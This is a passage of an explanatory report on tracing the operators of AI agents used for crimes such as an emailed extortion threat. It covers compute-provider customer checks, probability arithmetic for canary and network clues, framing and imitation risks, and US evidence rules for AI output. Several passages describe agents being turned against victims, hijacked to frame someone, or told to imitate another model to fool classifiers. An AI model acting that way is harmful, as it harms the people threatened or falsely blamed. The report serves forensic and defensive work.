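Money is probably the most dependable trail in crimes committed for profit. Google's researchers call the cost of good models and powerful computers one of the main barriers for attackers, and anyone who pays that cost honestly leaves a record. Those who steal the computing avoid leaving that record, but they still have to collect the proceeds. In Keller's case, the police can start without any technology because the email tells her to pay a particular invoice, which somebody issued. The issuer is an obvious suspect, but an outsider could have turned the agent against her. If the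 threat were intended only to frighten or humiliate her, there would be no invoice to trace.

An operator who runs a model privately may also use hosted services for other parts of the job. Help Net Security reports that a suspected North Korean group set up fake recruiter profiles with photos that carried SynthID, Google's watermark. The watermark confirmed that the photos were AI-generated but didn't identify who had requested them. It suggests which company to ask first, and that company may have a record of the account even if every message to the victims came from a local model.

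Finally, agents make mistakes of their own. Unit 42 notes that the Hermes Agent operator would not have left these traces if a human had done the work by hand. Any agent that knows whom it works for could make a similar mistake on a smaller scale. For example, an agent trying to be polite might well sign a threat with its operator's name. Careful operators will check for this, but an operator who reads everything an agent sends loses much of the benefit of using one.

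### Should computing companies check who their customers are?

Since the largest open models need data-centre hardware, some researchers want the companies that rent it out to verify their customers, as banks do. Egan and Heim set out the best-known version in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). The US Department of Commerce proposed a similar rule in January 2024. It would have required American cloud companies to identify foreign customers, record details such as their address, means of payment and network addresses, and report any who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not finalised the rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind it.

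Such a rule would help when the operator rents a machine, because the computing company is then the main lead. The company's files would contain a name instead of just a throwaway email address. Neither the company nor the police would have to read anyone's prompts, so the rule would be less intrusive than storing conversations for longer.

The threshold is hard to set. Egan and Heim's scheme targets the development of the most powerful models, which takes thousands of processors for months, so it can leave ordinary customers alone. Running a finished model takes far less computing power. Brandt could rent one graphics processor for an hour, for a few euros, and his order would look like those of many students and small firms. A threshold low enough to include him would require all of them to submit a passport. It would also create a large new collection of identity documents that thieves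 could steal.

Critics also expect criminals to move to hosting companies in countries without such a rule. Many probably would, but moving has drawbacks that weaken the objection. Foreign companies may be slower, more expensive or less reliable, and a victim can more easily block traffic from a little-known hosting company than from Amazon or Google. The rule wouldn't affect hardware at home, which is a serious gap for small models and will grow if they keep improving.

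Stolen accounts are a harder problem, because checking a customer's identity only at sign-up does not stop an intruder from taking over the account later. In Google's example, the company whose cloud account the intruder took over was a real business with a real address, so it would have passed any identity check. Espionage groups that install models in their victims' systems benefit from the victims' reputations in the same way.

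A check when a customer's behaviour changes would be more useful. The intruder in that case had to request more graphics processors to run the models at the desired scale. If the computing company had phoned the customer's number on file, somebody there could have said that nobody had made the request. Such a check would take a few minutes per request and would not affect the student who uses one processor. It might not reveal who the intruder was, but the login records would be hours old instead of months old.

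## How strong is the combined evidence, and would a court accept it?

Most clues about an agent are too weak on their own to identify anyone. A canary match can leave a hundred candidates, and many people can share a network address. Two such clues combined may still single out one account, and investigators can calculate how much each contributes.

### Two clues and 50,000 sessions

A likelihood ratio compares the chance of seeing a clue if a session is the right one with the chance of seeing it if the session is innocent. A clue with a ratio of 1 is useless, because it is equally common in both cases. To combine clues, the investigator takes the odds before any evidence and multiplies them by each ratio:

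odds after = odds before × ratio of clue 1 × ratio of clue 2

Suppose the police answer the threat to Maria Keller with a message that contains a canary, and a provider had 50,000 sessions active when the agent read it. Before any evidence, the odds that a particular session was the agent's are 1 to 49,999. In Chocron and colleagues' simulated conversations, the strict matching rule flagged 79.0% of marked sessions and 0.20% of innocent ones, so a match multiplies the odds by 395. The account behind one matching session also shares a network address with the mailbox that sent the threat. Assume that the right account would always show this link and that one innocent session in 1,000 would. These invented figures multiply the odds by another 1,000. The odds are then 395 × 1,000 / 49,999, or about 7.9 to 1, a probability of 89%.

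Counting sessions gives the same answer. About 100 innocent sessions match the canary, and on average 0.1 of them also matches the address. The right session matches both 79% of the time, so the odds that a session matching both is the right one are 0.79 to 0.1, or 7.9 to 1.

This assumes that the agent used this provider. If there is only an even chance that it did, the right session contributes 0.395 instead of 0.79, while the innocent sessions still contribute 0.1. The odds then fall to just under 4 to 1, a probability of about 80%.

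Both percentages apply to a matching session considered alone. If the provider tested all 50,000 sessions and only this one passed both tests, the probability that it is the right session rises from 89% to 97%, or from 80% to 87% if it is uncertain whether this is the right provider. An innocent match would usually appear alongside the right one, so a single match is more likely to be the right one. A provider should therefore report how many sessions it tested and how many matched, as well as the best match.

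The result also depends heavily on the type of agent. For hacking sessions, Chocron and colleagues' strictest rule flagged 96.9% of marked sessions and 1.80% of innocent ones, a ratio of only 54. Combining this ratio with the same network match would give a probability of about 52%.

### Counting the same fact twice

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the clues are independent. Suppose the investigator notices that the account and the mailbox also use the same hosting company, a match that would occur in one innocent session in 20. Multiplying by another 20 would raise the odds to 158 to 1, or 99.4%. But two accounts with the same network address will almost always have the same hosting company, so the new clue adds practically nothing and the probability is still about 89%.

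Partial overlap is harder to notice. Innocent sessions that match a canary by chance may tend to be long and run by agents on rented servers, where many customers share an address. If 1% of these sessions share the mailbox's address, instead of 0.1%, one innocent session passes both tests on average. The odds are then 0.79 to 1, and the probability drops from 89% to 44%. The investigator therefore needs to know how common the address is among sessions that match the canary, and only the provider can measure that.

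### Clues that somebody planted

A false-match rate doesn't account for the possibility that someone was framed. Suppose Keller's email contained a watermark specific to Brandt's account, with one chance in 10 billion of a coincidental match. If there is also one chance in 1,000 that somebody framed Brandt, for example by getting his agent to write the threat, the likelihood ratio can't exceed 1,000. A stricter detector wouldn't raise that limit, because the watermark would be genuine even if he had been framed.

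Imitation limits evidence from style in the same way. An operator could give an agent fifty of Brandt's public posts and tell it to write like him. A close match would then show only that the imitation had worked. Someone could also tell an agent to imitate another company's model in order to blame that model. In the AgentTrace experiment, a false identity in the system prompt was enough to fool a simple text classifier.

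A borrowed account can produce several false clues at once. In the OALABS case, the project history, settings and any saved login in the stolen Claude Code installation would all have pointed to the original owner. All three came from a single theft, so an investigator who treated them as independent would have become very confident about the wrong person.

Inferring a country from a language is even weaker. The Chinese messages in Operation Snowball don't show whether the operator works for a government. A state employee and a private criminal in the same city would both write in Chinese, so the likelihood ratio between those two explanations is about 1.

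### How sure is sure enough?

How sure an investigator needs to be depends on the harm a mistake would do. A simple rule is to act when the probability of being right exceeds

harm of acting wrongly / (harm of acting wrongly + harm of wrongly doing nothing)

If suspending an innocent account is four times as bad as leaving the guilty one active, the threshold for suspension is an 80% probability of guilt (4/5). The old maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer implies a threshold of about 91%. Courts generally refuse to put a number on reasonable doubt, and many people would want to be more than 91% sure before sending someone to prison.

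| Decision | Harm if it is wrong | Is 80% to 89% for one account enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Warn the operator | Some inconvenience | Yes; a much weaker lead may do |
| Suspend the account | An honest business loses its agent | Perhaps, for a short time and with a quick appeal |
| Name a state | Sanctions or retaliation against the wrong country | No; it doesn't show who directed the operator |
| Convict a person | An innocent person goes to prison | No; the account may not identify the person or show intent |

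A provider could even send a neutral request to all 100 customers whose sessions matched the canary, asking them to check what their agents were emailing. The main drawback is that a guilty operator would receive the request too.

Public statements that blame a state for an act often express confidence in words instead of percentages. Anthropic, for example, said with "high confidence" that China sponsored GTG-1002. In intelligence reports, "high confidence" normally describes the quality of the sources and reasoning, so a reader can't convert it into odds or compare it with the 89% in Keller's case.

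Sardianos and colleagues also grade evidence by its quality rather than its probability. Their HANSARD proposal has four tiers, the lowest of which supports only a hypothesis. A sealed and complete record from one witness can support a description of what happened and advice on repairs. Adding reruns can support a claim about the cause, and naming a responsible party requires independent witnesses. They expect most investigations to get no further than one sealed record, and warn that naming someone on that basis leads investigators to confidently blame the wrong party.

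Investigators need both kinds of assessment, since a ratio of 395 can't be trusted if somebody has altered the log. Keller's two clues come from separate organisations, the model provider and the webmail service. But neither sealed its records in advance, so under the proposal Brandt's guilt would still be a hypothesis. That standard seems too strict for deciding whether to search his computer, though not for deciding whether to convict him.

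### What a US court would ask

Suppose Brandt goes on trial in a US federal court. The prosecution must first authenticate each item, which means offering enough evidence for a jury to find that it is what the prosecution claims. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) describes this as a low standard. A provider can often meet it by certifying in writing that its computer produced the log.

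The prosecution should also be able to document the chain of custody: who copied the log or disk and when, where they kept it, and who had access. A hash from the time of copying can show that nobody has changed the copy since, but not that the original was accurate. A gap in the chain often reduces the weight the evidence gets rather than keeping it from the jury.

An expert who tells the jury that a canary match identifies Brandt's session must satisfy Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, because authentication doesn't show what the match means. The prosecution must show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury, is based on sufficient facts or data, uses reliable methods and applies them reliably to the case. Judges also consider the method's known error rate, one of several factors from the Supreme Court's 1993 *Daubert* decision.

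An exact code would be the easiest method to defend, because an expert could show the jury the same string in Keller's reply and in the log. Matches by planted features would be harder to defend, because nobody has measured their false-match rate on a provider's real traffic. A style classifier's error rate varies with the list of candidate models, so there is no single rate to report.

The defence should also be able to test the method. This could be difficult with a watermark, because providers restrict access to their detectors and keep the keys secret. The National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026) points out that companies are reluctant to reveal how their proprietary forensic tools work, although a reliability hearing may require error rates, validation studies and details of the training data. A court could let an independent expert run the detector under a confidentiality order.

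Chocron and colleagues suggest that a provider could run a canary search by analysing the model's internal activity, which it would store only briefly for that purpose. If the provider then deletes that data, the defence can't repeat the test. The police should therefore ask the provider to preserve the data, the classifier version and the match scores along with the conversation.

### The stalled rule on AI evidence

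Rule 702 clearly applies when an expert relies on AI, but it may not apply when someone else presents the AI's output. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026) summarises an article in which the law professor Jeffrey Bellin finds that no rule squarely prevents a victim or police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit. Keller could paste the threat into a chatbot, ask who wrote it and try to tell the jury the answer.

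Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap by applying the same reliability requirements when no party offers an expert witness. The federal advisory committee published a version covering "machine-generated" evidence for comment in August 2025. Critics told the committee the term was too broad. According to The National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the American Association for Justice feared the rule would cover location data and surveillance footage that courts already admit routinely. Others worried that parties with little money couldn't afford the necessary experts.

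In May 2026 the committee revised the draft but didn't send it forward. The new version covers "artificial intelligence" instead, requires notice to the other side and normally requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its result. In exceptional cases, a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. Under the accompanying note, judges would consider whether anyone had tested the system under similar conditions, whether outsiders had evaluated it and whether its output could be reproduced.

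The wording is still hard to apply. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that speakers at expert panels in October struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software. Under the revised definition, a classifier that looks for planted features would probably count as AI and a search for an exact code would not. A watermark detector mostly counts words, so it might or might not qualify.

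*Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026) reported on 3 November that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the wider project on AI rules. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had already estimated in May that no version of Rule 707 could take effect for more than three years.

The committee has also drafted a rule on deepfakes, which it is keeping in reserve. A party who claimed that AI had fabricated an item would have to give some evidence of this before the court investigated. The other side would then have to show that the item was more likely than not authentic. The draft would stop Brandt from challenging every transcript just by calling it a deepfake. It wouldn't apply if he accused the police of editing one by hand. The committee sees little urgency, since only 15 of 931 surveyed judges reported dealing with a deepfake challenge.

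Europe has no single equivalent of Rule 702. Sardianos and colleagues note that the EU laws relevant to their proposal leave admissibility to national procedure. In a German criminal trial, for example, the court normally chooses the expert, and the judges are free to decide how much weight to give the evidence. Brandt's lawyer would raise much the same objections to the canary match there, but mainly to persuade the judges to give it little weight rather than to keep it from a jury.

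### Chatbot logs in court so far

US courts already see chatbot logs as evidence. Infobae's *ChatGPT entra en escena judicial* (2026) cites a Washington Post count of at least 12 public cases in two years. The true number may be much higher because many investigative records never become public.

The most prominent example is the federal trial of Jonathan Rinderknecht over the 2025 Palisades fire in Los Angeles. Prosecutors showed the jury his ChatGPT logs, including a generated image of a burning city and a question about why he was so angry. In June 2026 the jury split 10–2 in favour of the defence, and the judge declared a mistrial. *Prosecutors used a man's ChatGPT logs* (Thubron, 2026) reports that one juror didn't think the logs proved anything and said she talked to the chatbot all the time herself. The court scheduled a retrial for October.

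In other cases, the logs contained more direct statements. *When Conversations with AI Become Evidence* (Malkin, 2026) describes a Virginia teenager who asked Snapchat's chatbot about shooting people who came onto his property "with hostile intent", and who was later sentenced to 25 years for murder. It also mentions a 19-year-old who described smashing car windscreens in messages to ChatGPT.

A Florida case comes closer to Keller's. OpenAI alerted the FBI to a ChatGPT user who repeatedly mentioned plans to harm a former girlfriend. Local police identified the woman and confirmed that the user, Darren Zhou, had sent her anonymous messages. He pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation. OpenAI's records thus helped identify the sender, but because of the plea, no jury had to decide whether those records were reliable.

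Two rulings from 2026 addressed whether lawyers can use such material, but not whether the logs are accurate. In *United States v. Heppner*, a federal judge held that reports a defendant had prepared with Claude, without his lawyer's involvement, were not privileged, as the law firm O'Melveny explains. In June, a New York state judge blocked a subpoena for a user's ChatGPT records in a private lawsuit because the records were protected legal research and case preparation, according to The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026).

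The published accounts of these cases mention no ruling on a watermark, a style match or a canary. Prosecutors mostly used the logs to show what a known suspect was thinking, which works because people type their own questions into a chatbot. But an agent's log may contain one sentence from the operator and thousands of lines from the model. If Brandt wrote only "be firm", a jury could not tell from the log whether he wanted Keller threatened, even if the log were fully authenticated.
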